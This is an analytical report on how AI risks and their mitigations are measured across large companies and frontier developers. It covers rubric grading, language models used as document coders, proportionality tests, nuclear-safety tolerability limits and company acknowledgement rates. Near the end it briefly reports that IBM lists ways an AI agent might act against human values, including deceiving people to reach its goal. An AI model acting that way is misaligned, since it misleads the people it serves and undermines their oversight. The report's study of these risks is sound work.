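The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses a rubric to grade frontier developers in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Graders give letter grades and convert them to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also sends companies a 34-question survey on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices. The survey lets developers report things they haven't published.

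Coverage is easier to check than a rubric grade, because anyone can look up the passage and see whether it mentions fraud. It can also be measured for hundreds of companies. But a company can score well by listing every risk in a single sentence. A rubric would give that sentence a poor grade, but the grade depends on its writers' opinions of good practice, which are harder to check. A company that disagrees with the Future of Life Institute about safety will get a bad grade from it even if the company describes its own approach in full.

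An average grade can also hide how the scores are distributed. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, standards and company policies on 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 means that the text doesn't mention the risk, 1 that it refers to it, 2 that it has some provisions to reduce it, and 3 that it also has a means of enforcement. The average was 0.64. That could mean that AI governance is shallow everywhere, with brief references to 64% of the risks and nothing more, or that it is excellent in a few places, with full marks on 21% of the risks and no mention of the rest.

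The rules for borderline cases also bias the results. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* caps the score for hopeful language in a preamble at 1, because Franklin preferred undercounting to overcounting. A company study using the same rule would give almost no credit for a page of ethical principles.

Hung and colleagues avoid some of these problems by reporting two numbers for each risk. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention the risk, and depth is the share of those documents that cover it well. If 40% of documents mention a risk and a quarter of those cover it well, then 10% of all documents cover it well. The result is the same if only 10% mention the risk but all of them cover it well. Reporting both numbers shows whether many documents mention a risk in passing or a few cover it in detail.

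Coverage is probably the better method for the 200 largest companies, many of which publish little about AI. It is less useful for a handful of frontier developers that all write at length about the same dangers, because the important differences between them are in the quality of their safeguards.

### How reliable are language models as coders?

The MIT group tried language models on government documents before using them on company documents. For *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that keeps an archive of AI laws, standards and proposals. According to CSET, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then classified more than 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI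 Governance Landscape* (2026) announced the April 2026 update, which extended this to more than 1,000.

Neither CSET's summary nor the description of the pilot by Hung and colleagues, who used the model's classifications, gives a figure for how closely the chosen model agreed with the reviewers, so it is hard to know how much error to expect in the results. The test was also small. Six documents require 144 judgements about the 24 risks, but a rare risk might not appear in any of the six, and then the test can't show whether the model would recognise it. Because the model was chosen as the best of five on such a small test, its score was probably a little higher than it would be on a larger one.

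The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, has since warned that the model tends to mark a risk as covered when a document merely contains language about governance. It recommends treating the scores as broad patterns, not precise measurements. The error is worst for "governance failure", the risk that laws and institutions fail to keep up with AI. Under the coding rules, a document that sets up a regulator doesn't cover this risk unless it describes how the regulator might fail. The pilot's preliminary findings still ranked governance failure among the three most covered risks. In an online note to its *AI Governance Map*, the initiative says the model identifies this category too poorly for anyone to use that result.

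Hung and colleagues used the same model to code their documents, yet they still list governance among the risks that get the most attention from the US government. They state the stricter rule, but it helps only if the model follows it. A company study could easily make the same error, since most large companies write about their AI committees and principles, but few write about how these might fail.

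*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a blog post by learnbydoingwithsteven summarizing the April 2026 update, reports that the researchers replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one because it was more reliable. Fewer levels leave less room for disagreement, but a scale that runs only from no coverage to good coverage can't distinguish a mitigation that a company describes from one it has shown to work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes a systematic validation study as still under way, with spot-checks in the meantime.

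*AIReg-Bench* (2025) tested ten models on a related task, rating from 1 to 5 how well technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. It compared their ratings with the median rating of a team of legal experts. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.62 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.86 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is much better than chance, and newer models may do better still. But the version of kappa used is lenient about small errors, counting a one-point error as only a sixteenth as serious as a four-point error. A language model had also written the documents, which are probably tidier than a bank's annual report.

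Finding the relevant passages may be harder for models than classifying them. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected recommended mitigations from published frameworks and planned to use language models for much of the work. The models sometimes overlooked mitigations, merged several into one, or invented some, so the researchers checked every entry by hand. They found the models more useful for suggesting categories, since a person reviewed each suggestion anyway. The models dated from the first half of 2025, and current ones may make fewer such mistakes. But if a model overlooks a passage in a company's report, the company appears not to have addressed the subject, and a reviewer who checks only the passages the model found won't notice the error.

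### A common list of mitigations

To record what companies do about risks, and not just which risks they name, coders need a second list of categories. Saeri and colleagues built one in a 2025 scan, which extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and research organisations. They grouped the mitigations from four of the documents, tried the groups on another document, revised them, and did this three times. The taxonomy has four categories and 23 subcategories, and 815 of the 831 mitigations (98%) fit into it.

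| Category | Examples of mitigations |
|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | A risk committee; protection for whistleblowers; rules that pause a release when a model becomes too capable |
| Technical and security | Guarding a model against theft; training it to follow human intentions; filtering what goes in and comes out |
| Operational process | Outside audits; identity checks on customers; releasing a model in stages; plans for an emergency shutdown |
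| Transparency and accountability | Publishing test results; reporting incidents; giving outside researchers access |

The number of entries for a mitigation in the database is a poor guide to its importance. Two documents, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 entries (45%), so the counts depend heavily on how finely those two documents divided their advice. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) cautions that a frequently mentioned mitigation may be neither important nor widely used. It cites model alignment (making a model follow human values and intentions) as rarely mentioned but fundamental to preventing catastrophes.

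A comparison with expert ratings requires the taxonomy to connect each mitigation to a risk, but the source documents are weakest on this point. Seven of the 13 make the connection explicitly. For example, the Unified Control Framework links a system for checking a model's alignment to the risk that AI pursues its own goals. Two documents only imply a connection, for example by recommending "model evaluation of dangerous capabilities", and the other four make none. A mitigation without a stated risk often can't be matched to one. Removing material from a model's training data could protect privacy, reduce toxic output or prevent the model from learning how to make a virus, and a coder can't know which unless the company explains it. In their company study, Saeri and colleagues therefore recommend asking companies to state which risks they face and which mitigations address them.

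*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticises the taxonomy for relying only on published frameworks, and adds categories based on how organisations responded to real AI incidents. The criticism is fair, since a list of recommendations can miss things that companies do. But responses to past incidents contain little about catastrophes that haven't happened yet. The MIT group's own list has also grown, and its November 2026 repository contains 2,206 mitigations from 47 frameworks.

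### What a document can prove

Even perfect coding would measure only what companies publish, which Saeri and colleagues call an imperfect proxy for the risks companies recognise. A company may, for example, keep quiet about its precautions to preserve an advantage over competitors.

A company's silence about a risk is stronger evidence of neglect when companies that manage the risk usually write about it. Suppose that 50 out of 100 companies manage a certain risk well, and that 25 of those 50 publish something about it, compared with 5 of the other 50. Of the 70 companies that publish nothing, 25 (36%) manage the risk well. A silent company is therefore more likely than not to be neglecting the risk, but it would be wrong to assume that all 70 are. Publishing is stronger evidence in this example, because 25 of the 30 companies that publish (83%) manage the risk well.

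Now suppose that 45 of the 50 well-managed companies publish. Only 50 companies are silent, and 5 of them (10%) manage the risk. Silence is much stronger evidence against a frontier developer that publishes a long technical report with every model than against a retailer that publishes one annual report. If the developer describes its tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons in detail but never mentions deception, the most likely explanation is that it didn't test for deception or didn't like the results. A legal duty to publish also makes silence stronger evidence, because it removes most of the innocent reasons for silence.

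A published statement about risk is weaker evidence of a company's care when it uses stock phrases. If nearly every company writes that AI "may produce biased or inaccurate results", the sentence doesn't help coders tell careful companies from careless ones. Lawyers can copy such sentences from other companies' reports. Coders can allow for this by checking whether a sentence would be equally true of any other company, whether it has changed since the previous year, and whether it mentions a specific product, number or person in charge.

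Some stock phrases look like mitigations but describe very little, such as a company's report of a "robust risk management process". "Risk management" and "testing and auditing" together account for 30% of the mitigations in the 2025 scan, partly because the terms are so broad. The MIT AI Risk Initiative worries that an organisation could do almost anything that identifies or reduces a risk and believe, or claim, that it practises risk management. Even specialists find the terms unclear. In a 2023 survey of experts on 50 safety practices, which the Initiative cites, 26% answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, more than for any other practice.

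Secrecy is sometimes justified. If a developer explains exactly how its filter recognises questions about nerve gas, people who want to make it can get around the filter more easily. This problem is greatest for weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, so a study that gives more detailed documents higher scores will tend to underrate developers' responses to these risks. But security justifies withholding only some details, and a developer can still publish that the filter exists, who tested it and how often it failed.

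The usual reply to these objections is that outsiders can hold a company only to what it discloses. Saeri and colleagues make a similar argument, writing that neither regulators nor researchers can inspect how a company manages its AI risks. This is broadly true for researchers, customers and the public, but not for bank supervisors, who can examine banks' internal records. The reply also rightly puts the burden of disclosure on the company, which knows what it does about a risk and can usually publish a summary at little expense. A company that chooses not to publish has little reason to complain that people don't trust it.

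But the reply justifies only the claim that a company hasn't shown that it manages a risk, not that it does nothing. A regulator who assumed the company does nothing might force careful companies to write reports while careless ones learned to copy the expected wording. The reply also doesn't make it fair to compare companies when they have different legal duties to publish, or when one has better reasons for secrecy.

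Asking companies directly would fill some of the gaps. Thompson says the MIT group still wants to find out what organisations do privately, and suggests a survey. Survey answers are also statements by the company, so they are no more reliable than its publications unless somebody checks them. But a survey asks every company the same questions, so a refusal to answer is more informative than a missing paragraph in an annual report.

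## When is a response proportionate to a risk?

Even with a complete table of risks and responses, researchers still have to decide what "proportionate" means. It can mean that a company does most about the largest risks, or that each risk's share of the company's effort matches its share of the experts' concern. It can also mean that the company has reduced each risk to a level that society will accept, or that it spends money where doing so removes the most risk. Each meaning requires a different test, and a company can pass one and fail another.

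In a hypothetical example, a general-purpose AI developer's documents describe 40 mitigations for the five risks that the MIT panel rated most severe. The table shows these mitigations alongside the panel's estimates of the chance that each risk causes a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual.

| Risk domain | Chance of catastrophe | Share of concern | Mitigations described | Share of response | Ratio of shares |
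|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 23.9% | 12 | 30% | 1.25 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 23.4% | 16 | 40% | 1.71 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 20.0% | 2 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 18.5% | 2 | 5% | 0.27 |
| False information | 12.8% | 14.2% | 8 | 20% | 1.40 |

### Matching the order of the risks

Under the rank test, the company should do most about the largest risk, the next most about the second largest, and so on. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely it does this. Researchers rank the risks once by the chance of catastrophe and once by the number of mitigations, and take the difference d between each risk's two ranks. If there are n risks and no ties, then:

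rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

In the order of the table, the panel's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the company's are 2, 1, 4.5, 4.5 and 3. Power centralization and competitive dynamics have two mitigations each, so they share fourth and fifth place. The squared differences add up to 8.5, and the formula gives 0.575. The tie makes this slightly inaccurate, and the exact method, the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, gives 0.56.

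Five risks are too few to tell whether a correlation of 0.56 reflects a moderately good match or chance. There are 60 ways to assign the five counts to the risks, and 12 of them give a correlation at least that high, so a company that assigned them at random would do this well one time in five. With all 24 risks, a correlation of 0.56 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The result also depends on which of the panel's rankings researchers use. Under the ranking by mean severity, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tie for first place, and the correlation for the same company documents drops to 0.34.

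The rank test does not measure how much more the company does about one risk than another. If the company had described 30, 4, 3, 2 and 1 mitigations, in the order of the table, it would score a perfect 1 even though three quarters of its mitigations addressed a single risk.

### Matching the size of the risks

The share test takes size into account. For each risk:

ratio of shares = (the risk's mitigations ÷ all mitigations) ÷ (concern about the risk ÷ total concern)

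A ratio of 1 means that the risk gets its share. This test is the closest of the four to the ISO 31000 advice to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. The invented company gives weapons and cyberattacks 1.71 times their share and power centralization a quarter of its share.

Each risk's share is its probability divided by the sum of all five probabilities, which is 89.9%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities, so this sum is not the chance of a catastrophe from AI. It is used only to turn the estimates into weights that add up to 100%.

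The panel's uncertainty makes little difference to the largest gaps. Using the bottom of the interval for power centralization would raise the company's ratio only to 0.35.

But the panel's estimates are close together, so the order barely affects the result of the share test. Suppose another company describes 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 mitigations, with the fewest for dangerous capabilities and the most for false information. This exactly reverses the panel's ranking, so the company's rank correlation is −1. Yet its ratios run from 0.63 to 1.76, so no risk falls as far short of its share as two do at the first company. A company does very badly on the share test only if it almost ignores a risk. That may be the failure that matters most, because the panel's ranking within the top five can't be trusted much.

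Neither test measures how much a company does in total. If the invented company halved its mitigations to 6, 8, 1, 1 and 4, its rank correlation and ratios would not change.

### Bringing the risk below a limit

The tolerance test is about the result. A response is adequate if:

residual risk ≤ stated tolerance

Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation, and risk tolerance is the level of risk that a company, regulator or society is prepared to accept. A response is proportionate if it brings residual risk within that tolerance, regardless of how many mitigations it includes.

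We can't tell from the company's documents whether it passes, because a list of mitigations doesn't show how much risk remains. The panel's estimates under pragmatic mitigations give a rough idea. With a tolerance of 10% over five years, competitive dynamics passes at 7%, even though the company has done little about it, while dangerous capabilities fails at 12%. With a tolerance of 1%, all five risks fail. But these estimates are for the whole world after companies and governments have made an effort, so they don't show how much risk remains after this company's own measures.

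The company could estimate its own residual risk, but it has reasons to underestimate it. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, write that teams building AI systems are under pressure to describe risks as manageable, because a high rating can delay a release or require spending on controls. They propose replacing questions such as "How likely is a bias incident?" with questions about facts that others can check, such as whether the company has tested for bias and how often incidents have happened before. This would make the ratings easier to audit, but it wouldn't produce a probability, so it couldn't show that a risk is below a numerical limit.

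### Spending where it removes the most risk

The cost-effectiveness test compares what each mitigation achieves with what it costs:

risk removed per dollar = (expected harm before − expected harm after) ÷ cost

A company should spend its next dollar where it would reduce expected harm the most. Suppose that $1 million spent on securing a model against theft would reduce expected harm by $30 million, and $1 million spent on filtering false statements would reduce it by $5 million. The company should spend the money on security, even if false statements do more harm overall. Its response is disproportionate if it could reduce total expected harm by moving money from one risk to another.

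A company should spend in proportion to the size of each risk only in the special case where every doubling of spending removes the same fraction of the original harm, whatever the risk. Each doubling then prevents twice as much harm when the risk is twice as large, so the company should spend twice as much on that risk. We can't assume this holds for AI, because some risks may have cheap and effective remedies, while spending may hardly reduce others at all.

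The MIT panel didn't rate particular mitigations, so the nearest substitute is how much the chance of catastrophe falls between its two scenarios, which Saeri and colleagues report. The fall is 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, 7 for power centralization, and somewhere between 3 and 8 for false information. Ranking the risks by the size of this fall moves competitive dynamics from fourth place to joint first. It also lowers the invented company's rank correlation from 0.56 to between 0.08 and 0.24, which is close to no relation.

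Competitive dynamics started lower than power centralization and still fell further, so the size of the fall doesn't simply reflect where each risk started. But the three-point difference between the two risks could be noise.

A more serious problem is that the panel imagined efforts by organisations and governments everywhere, and one developer can't end a race alone. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to competitors while society as a whole benefits. Addressing competitive dynamics may be a poor use of a company's money if only its own costs and influence count, but one of the best uses if society's costs count.

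Whether the company's two mitigations for competitive dynamics are proportionate therefore depends on the test. They are about a quarter of what the share test requires, but they may be enough under a 10% tolerance, since the panel expects the risk to fall to 7%. If the panel's two scenarios are a fair guide to what effort achieves, the company should do more about competitive dynamics before it does more about other risks.

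### What counts as one mitigation?

One objection to the rank and share tests is that mitigations have no common unit. The 40 mitigations might include both a form for staff complaints and a system that stops a model from explaining how to make nerve gas, and the tests would count each as one. A company could also double its score by describing each measure as two. Spending or staff time per risk would be a better unit, if companies published it.

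One way to test the count is to work out how wrong it would have to be to change the verdict. For power centralization to reach a ratio of 1, each of its two mitigations would have to be worth nearly five of the others. For weapons and cyberattacks, the company could drop several minor measures without falling below its share. So the count is good enough to identify power centralization as a possible gap, but not to grade companies or rank one slightly above another. A reader can then judge whether the two mitigations are unusually strong. They might be, since a rule that lets an independent body overrule the company's owners could easily matter more than five filters.

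### Safeguards that cover several risks

A single safeguard can also reduce several risks. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that enables cyberattacks, generates disinformation and speeds up weapons development. Training the system to follow human intentions, protecting it against theft, and filtering its inputs and outputs could reduce all three risks. If a coder assigns each safeguard to only one risk, the other risks it reduces will look neglected.

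Researchers can deal with this by counting a shared safeguard once under every risk it covers, or by dividing it between them. Suppose eight of the invented company's 16 mitigations for weapons and cyberattacks also reduce dangerous capabilities. If the coder counts them under both risks, dangerous capabilities has 20 mitigations and weapons still has 16. If the coder divides them equally, dangerous capabilities has 16 and weapons has 12. Either way, dangerous capabilities moves into first place, as in the panel's ranking, and the rank correlation rises from 0.56 to 0.67.

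The ratio for power centralization stays at 0.25 if the coder divides the shared safeguards and drops to 0.21 if the coder counts them twice. It would improve only if some of the safeguards also spread power more widely, and many would not. Restricting a capable model to a few approved customers, for example, makes misuse less likely but lets fewer people use the model's power. A full account would subtract something for side effects like this, which a count of mitigations can't do.

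### Risks that a developer can't solve alone

Some risks are not a developer's to solve, so it seems unfair to expect a full share of effort on them. No safety team can train economies of scale in computing out of a model, for example, and the panel saw these as one cause of power centralization. A fairer share test would multiply the concern about each risk by the developer's responsibility for it:

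weighted concern = chance of catastrophe × responsibility

Adjusting for developers' responsibility changes the ratios only a little, because the panel held developers of general-purpose AI highly responsible for nearly every risk. If their responsibility is 5 out of 5 for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and 4 out of 5 for the other three risks, the ratio for power centralization rises from 0.25 to 0.28 and the ratio for competitive dynamics from 0.27 to 0.30. Both ratios would reach 1 only if developers' responsibility for these two risks were less than a fifth of their responsibility for the others. That is a slightly larger gap than the one between the lowest score on the panel's scale, 1 ("not at all responsible"), and the highest, 5.

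The panel's single score for duty, causal influence and ability suits the share test, where all three are relevant. Only ability matters directly for the cost-effectiveness test, because being to blame for a risk doesn't make a company's mitigations more effective.

Limited ability also doesn't justify doing nothing. A developer that can't restructure its market can still support rules that bind both it and its competitors, or agree with those competitors on minimum safety tests before release. Coders who look only for technical safeguards will miss such measures. The weighting matters much more for companies that use AI but don't develop it and have little influence over any of the five risks.

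### Safeguards that the ratings already include

The panel rated the risk that remains after existing safeguards, so the share test can make successful work look excessive. In the example, false information has 1.40 times its share of mitigations. Suppose the company's eight mitigations, and similar ones elsewhere, had cut the chance of a catastrophe from 25% to 12.8%. Measured against the original 25%, the ratio would be 0.82, and the company would be doing slightly too little about false information rather than too much.

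A fair comparison would match all of a company's mitigations with an estimate of the risk before any mitigation, or match the panel's ratings with only the mitigations the company has added since. A study could make the second comparison by coding documents from two years. That would also come closer to the cost-effectiveness test, which is about the next dollar spent rather than past spending.

But existing safeguards can't explain why the company puts so little effort into power centralization and competitive dynamics. For 5% of the mitigations to be the right share for each of these risks, the other three risks would have needed an average chance of catastrophe of 104% before any safeguards, which is impossible. This assumes that existing safeguards have hardly reduced the two neglected risks. If safeguards have reduced them more than that, the original risks were larger and the shortfall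 is worse.

### Tolerability limits in nuclear power and aviation

The tolerance test avoids most of these problems with counting, but somebody has to set the limit. British nuclear regulators have done so in detail. The Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk if they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible.

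The regulator therefore uses two limits. It refuses risks above the upper limit and asks for no further precautions against risks below the lower one. The operator must make risks between the two "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until further reductions would no longer be worth their cost. So even a regulator that starts with a tolerance uses a form of the cost-effectiveness test for the risks in the middle.

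For individuals, the limits refer to the chance of death per year:

| Level of risk | Chance of death per year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Most that workers in any industry should tolerate | 1 in 1,000 | High-risk groups within industries such as mining |
| Most that a member of the public should tolerate from any large plant | 1 in 10,000 | Death in a traffic accident |
| Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | 1 in 100,000 | – |
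| Broadly acceptable to anyone | 1 in 1 million | Electrocution at home |

Limits on individual risk are not enough for large accidents, because they don't reflect how many people die together or the damage to land and the economy. The regulator wanted a single measure of the total harm but had no agreed way to calculate one, so it looked at other disasters that Britain guards against. The builders of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from floods, had to keep the chance of water coming over the top below 1 in 1,000 a year. At Canvey Island, an industrial site on the Thames, safety improvements had reduced the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. The regulator tentatively concluded from these cases that 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that society would tolerate for a major disaster, and that people might reasonably demand a lower risk where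 they had a choice, as with nuclear power.

The 1988 edition suggested a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of modern reactors. A considerable accident was one that would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, immediately or eventually. The 1992 edition suggested a limit for each plant instead, because nobody could predict the risks of future designs.

The Health and Safety Executive later used the nuclear method as the basis for its general approach to workplace and industrial risks, and tolerability is still central to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's decisions. Companies calculate their plants' risks to check that they comply. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, for example, compares the calculated risks of a proposed British reactor with numerical targets, the strictest of which correspond to the broadly acceptable level. Meeting those targets helps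 show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, but isn't enough on its own.

Aviation has a comparable limit for equipment. Under US and European certification guidance, manufacturers of large airliners should show that any failure that would cause a catastrophic crash is likely less than about once in a billion flight hours. The Health and Safety Executive's figure for accidents as a whole is a prediction rather than a limit. It estimated a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year that a crash in Britain would kill at least 500 people.

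### Would a 10% chance be intolerable there?

Thompson told MIT Sloan that people would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable in a mature technology such as nuclear power or aviation. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, or 1 in 48. That is about 20 times the British limit for a major disaster (1 in 1,000 a year) and 200 times the 1988 limit for a programme of reactors. The catastrophe would also kill far more people, a million or more compared with at most about a thousand. To meet even the looser limit, the true chance over five years would have to be no more than about 0.5%, a twentieth of the panel's estimate.

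The same risk could fall within the limit for individuals. If a catastrophe killed one million of the world's eight billion people, each person's chance of dying in it would be 1 in 8,000. Multiplied by 1 in 48, this gives an average risk of about 1 in 380,000 a year, well below the limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public exposed to a large plant. The regulator would still require every reasonable precaution, because the risk is above 1 in a million, but wouldn't reject the risk on this ground alone. If the catastrophe killed 100 million people, the individual risk would be about 1 in 3,800 a year and would exceed the limit. So Thompson's claim is right about the limits for major disasters, which are more relevant here, but not about every limit that nuclear regulators use.

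The comparison may also be unfair, because the panel's figures are averages of personal judgements, whereas nuclear engineers calculate the chance of an accident from how often parts fail and how many safety systems would have to fail together. But nuclear estimates also rely partly on judgement. The Health and Safety Executive admits that it had too few past cases to estimate how often operators misunderstand what a reactor is doing, and it judged that human factors could make a large release of radioactivity up to ten times as likely. Weak evidence also doesn't make a risk smaller. A nuclear operator would not get permission to build just because it couldn't calculate its accident risk.

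A better objection is that the panel's top level of catastrophe includes losses of $100 billion without a single death. Single hurricanes have cost more than that, and countries live with the risk. If much of the panel's 10% comes from purely financial losses, comparing it with a limit for deadly accidents makes AI look worse than it should. The panel didn't report separate probabilities for deaths, losses and political harm, so nobody can remove the financial part.

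The limits also apply to a particular plant or one country's reactors, while the panel rated all AI in the world, so it is hard to judge any one developer by them. If ten developers contributed equally to a risk of 2.1% a year, each would be responsible for about 0.2%, or 1 in 480, which is still twice the British limit for a major disaster. With 30 developers, each would be within the limit, but the total risk would be the same. A limit for AI would therefore have to be set for the whole industry and then divided among developers.

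Defenders of AI might also say that its benefits are larger than those of nuclear power and justify a larger risk. The British approach leaves some room for this, since tolerating a risk means weighing it against a benefit. Limits also vary, and Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists figures from 1 in 1,000 a year for Canadian dams to 1 in a million for nuclear facilities in the United States. But a large benefit doesn't cancel an upper limit, which is meant to rule out some risks however large their benefits. The benefit also has to go to the people who bear the risk, or they have little reason to agree to it.

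The strongest reason not to adopt the nuclear figures unchanged is that Britain set them through a public process. The Health and Safety Executive published its first proposals for comment, and a public inquiry into a new power station at Hinkley Point then examined them. The inquiry's inspector wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public, ten times stricter than the regulator's, and the regulator adopted it as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. The regulator also insisted that the final judgement belonged to Parliament and the public. The 10% in the MIT study is a convenient round number that did not come from any such process, so a developer that brought every risk down to 9% would not have met a limit that anyone had agreed to accept.

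## Which risks do the largest companies acknowledge?

Companies publish too little to apply most of these tests. In their company study, Saeri and colleagues used a simpler test of whether the largest companies mention each risk at all. In early 2026, 32 of the world's 100 largest listed companies had not acknowledged any of the 24 AI risks in a public document. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 62% had not acknowledged any (95% interval 54–70%).

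The estimate for the 1,000 largest companies is much worse because smaller companies write less about AI risk. About 65 of the 100 sampled companies ranked 101 to 1,000 acknowledged no risks. The average company in the top 100 acknowledged 2.9 risks, compared with 1.1 in the top 1,000.

Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one mitigation, so at least three reported a mitigation without naming any AI risk.

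### Rates for each risk

The table orders the risks by how much they concern the MIT panel, measured as the chance, under business as usual, that a risk causes severe or catastrophic harm by 2030. Severe and catastrophic are the top two of the panel's five levels of harm. The developers are the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI models. Readers can work out the rates for the other 87 by subtraction.

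| Risk domain | Panel's chance of severe or catastrophic harm | 100 largest | 1,000 largest (estimate) | 13 developers | Other 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 54% | 4% | 0.4% | 31% | 0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 53% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| False information | 52% | 16% | 8.8% | 46% | 11% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50% | 35% | 16.1% | 62% | 31% |
| Power centralization | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
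| Governance failure | 48% | 7% | 2.5% | 23% | 5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 48% | 12% | 3.9% | 46% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 47% | 3% | 3.0% | 8% | 2% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 44% | 15% | 2.4% | 69% | 7% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 26% | 11.6% | 69% | 20% |
| Environmental harm | 40% | 16% | 6.1% | 54% | 10% |
| Discrimination | 39% | 41% | 18.5% | 85% | 34% |
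| AI misalignment | 39% | 2% | 0.2% | 15% | 0% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 37% | 25% | 10.6% | 69% | 18% |
| Loss of human agency | 36% | 4% | 0.4% | 15% | 2% |
| Fraud and scams | 36% | 29% | 11.0% | 46% | 26% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 36% | 18% | 3.6% | 46% | 14% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 35% | 6% | 1.5% | 23% | 3% |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 4% | 1.3% | 15% | 2% |
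| Multi-agent risks | 34% | 1% | 0.1% | 8% | 0% |
| Lack of transparency | 32% | 19% | 7.3% | 23% | 18% |
| Toxic content | 29% | 9% | 1.8% | 54% | 2% |
| AI welfare | not usable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five risks make up 53% of all acknowledgements by the 100 largest companies: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and devaluation of human effort. The panel put only weapons and cyberattacks from this list among the five most severe risks. Among the other four most severe risks, false information got a middling 16%, dangerous capabilities got 4%, and power centralization and competitive dynamics were not acknowledged at all.

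The largest companies were much more likely to acknowledge several risks that worried the panel less. Lack of transparency ranks 22nd of the 23 rated risks by severity but sixth by acknowledgement. Fraud ranks joint 17th by severity and third by acknowledgement.

Only one of the 200 companies sampled acknowledged competitive dynamics. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher of professional information, wrote that some vendors "may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive, but it was describing other companies' conduct rather than its own. No company acknowledged power centralization, though given sampling error, up to 2.7% of the 1,000 largest companies, or 27, might do so.

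### Sectors

Technology companies acknowledge far more risks than anyone else, as the averages for each sector show.

| Sector | Companies in the top 100 | Mean number of risks, top 100 | Mean number, top 1,000 (estimate) | Most often acknowledged in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information (software, telecoms, media, search) | 18 | 7.1 | 3.8 | Discrimination and weapons and cyberattacks (72% each) |
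| Computers and electronics | 14 | 3.0 | 1.2 | Weapons and cyberattacks (50%) |
| Finance and insurance | 21 | 2.9 | 1.4 | Fraud and scams (52%) |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 8 | 2.6 | 0.5 | Discrimination (50%) |
| Chemicals and pharmaceuticals | 11 | 2.4 | 1.6 | Discrimination (64%) |
| Other manufacturing, mining, farming and construction | 25 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Weapons and cyberattacks (20%) |
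| Other services | 3 | 0 | 1.7 | None |

Some of these priorities make sense. Banks write mostly about fraud, which the panel considered a serious danger to them, and drug companies write about biased data, which could make a medicine look safer for some patients than it is. But 10 of the 21 largest finance companies never mention AI-enabled fraud, and none of the 11 chemical and pharmaceutical companies acknowledge the risk of weapons and cyberattacks, although software that designs medicines could in principle help someone design a poison.

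The sector estimates for the top 1,000 companies are very rough. The estimate for the information sector, for example, is based on only seven companies outside the top 100.

### Listed AI developers

The 13 developers acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks, compared with about 2.1 for the other 87 companies. Only four developers acknowledged dangerous capabilities and only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the other companies acknowledged either risk, but the developers' omissions are more telling than those of a company like Coca-Cola, because the expert panel rated developers' responsibility for each at 4.9 out of 5, higher than for any other risk. By contrast, 11 of the 13 developers acknowledged discrimination.

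Of the two companies that acknowledged misalignment, IBM wrote much more about it than Alphabet. IBM listed several ways an AI agent might act against human values, including deceiving people to reach its goal. The passage that Saeri and colleagues quote from Alphabet's May 2024 safety framework says only that protection against misaligned systems "may require additional Framework components".

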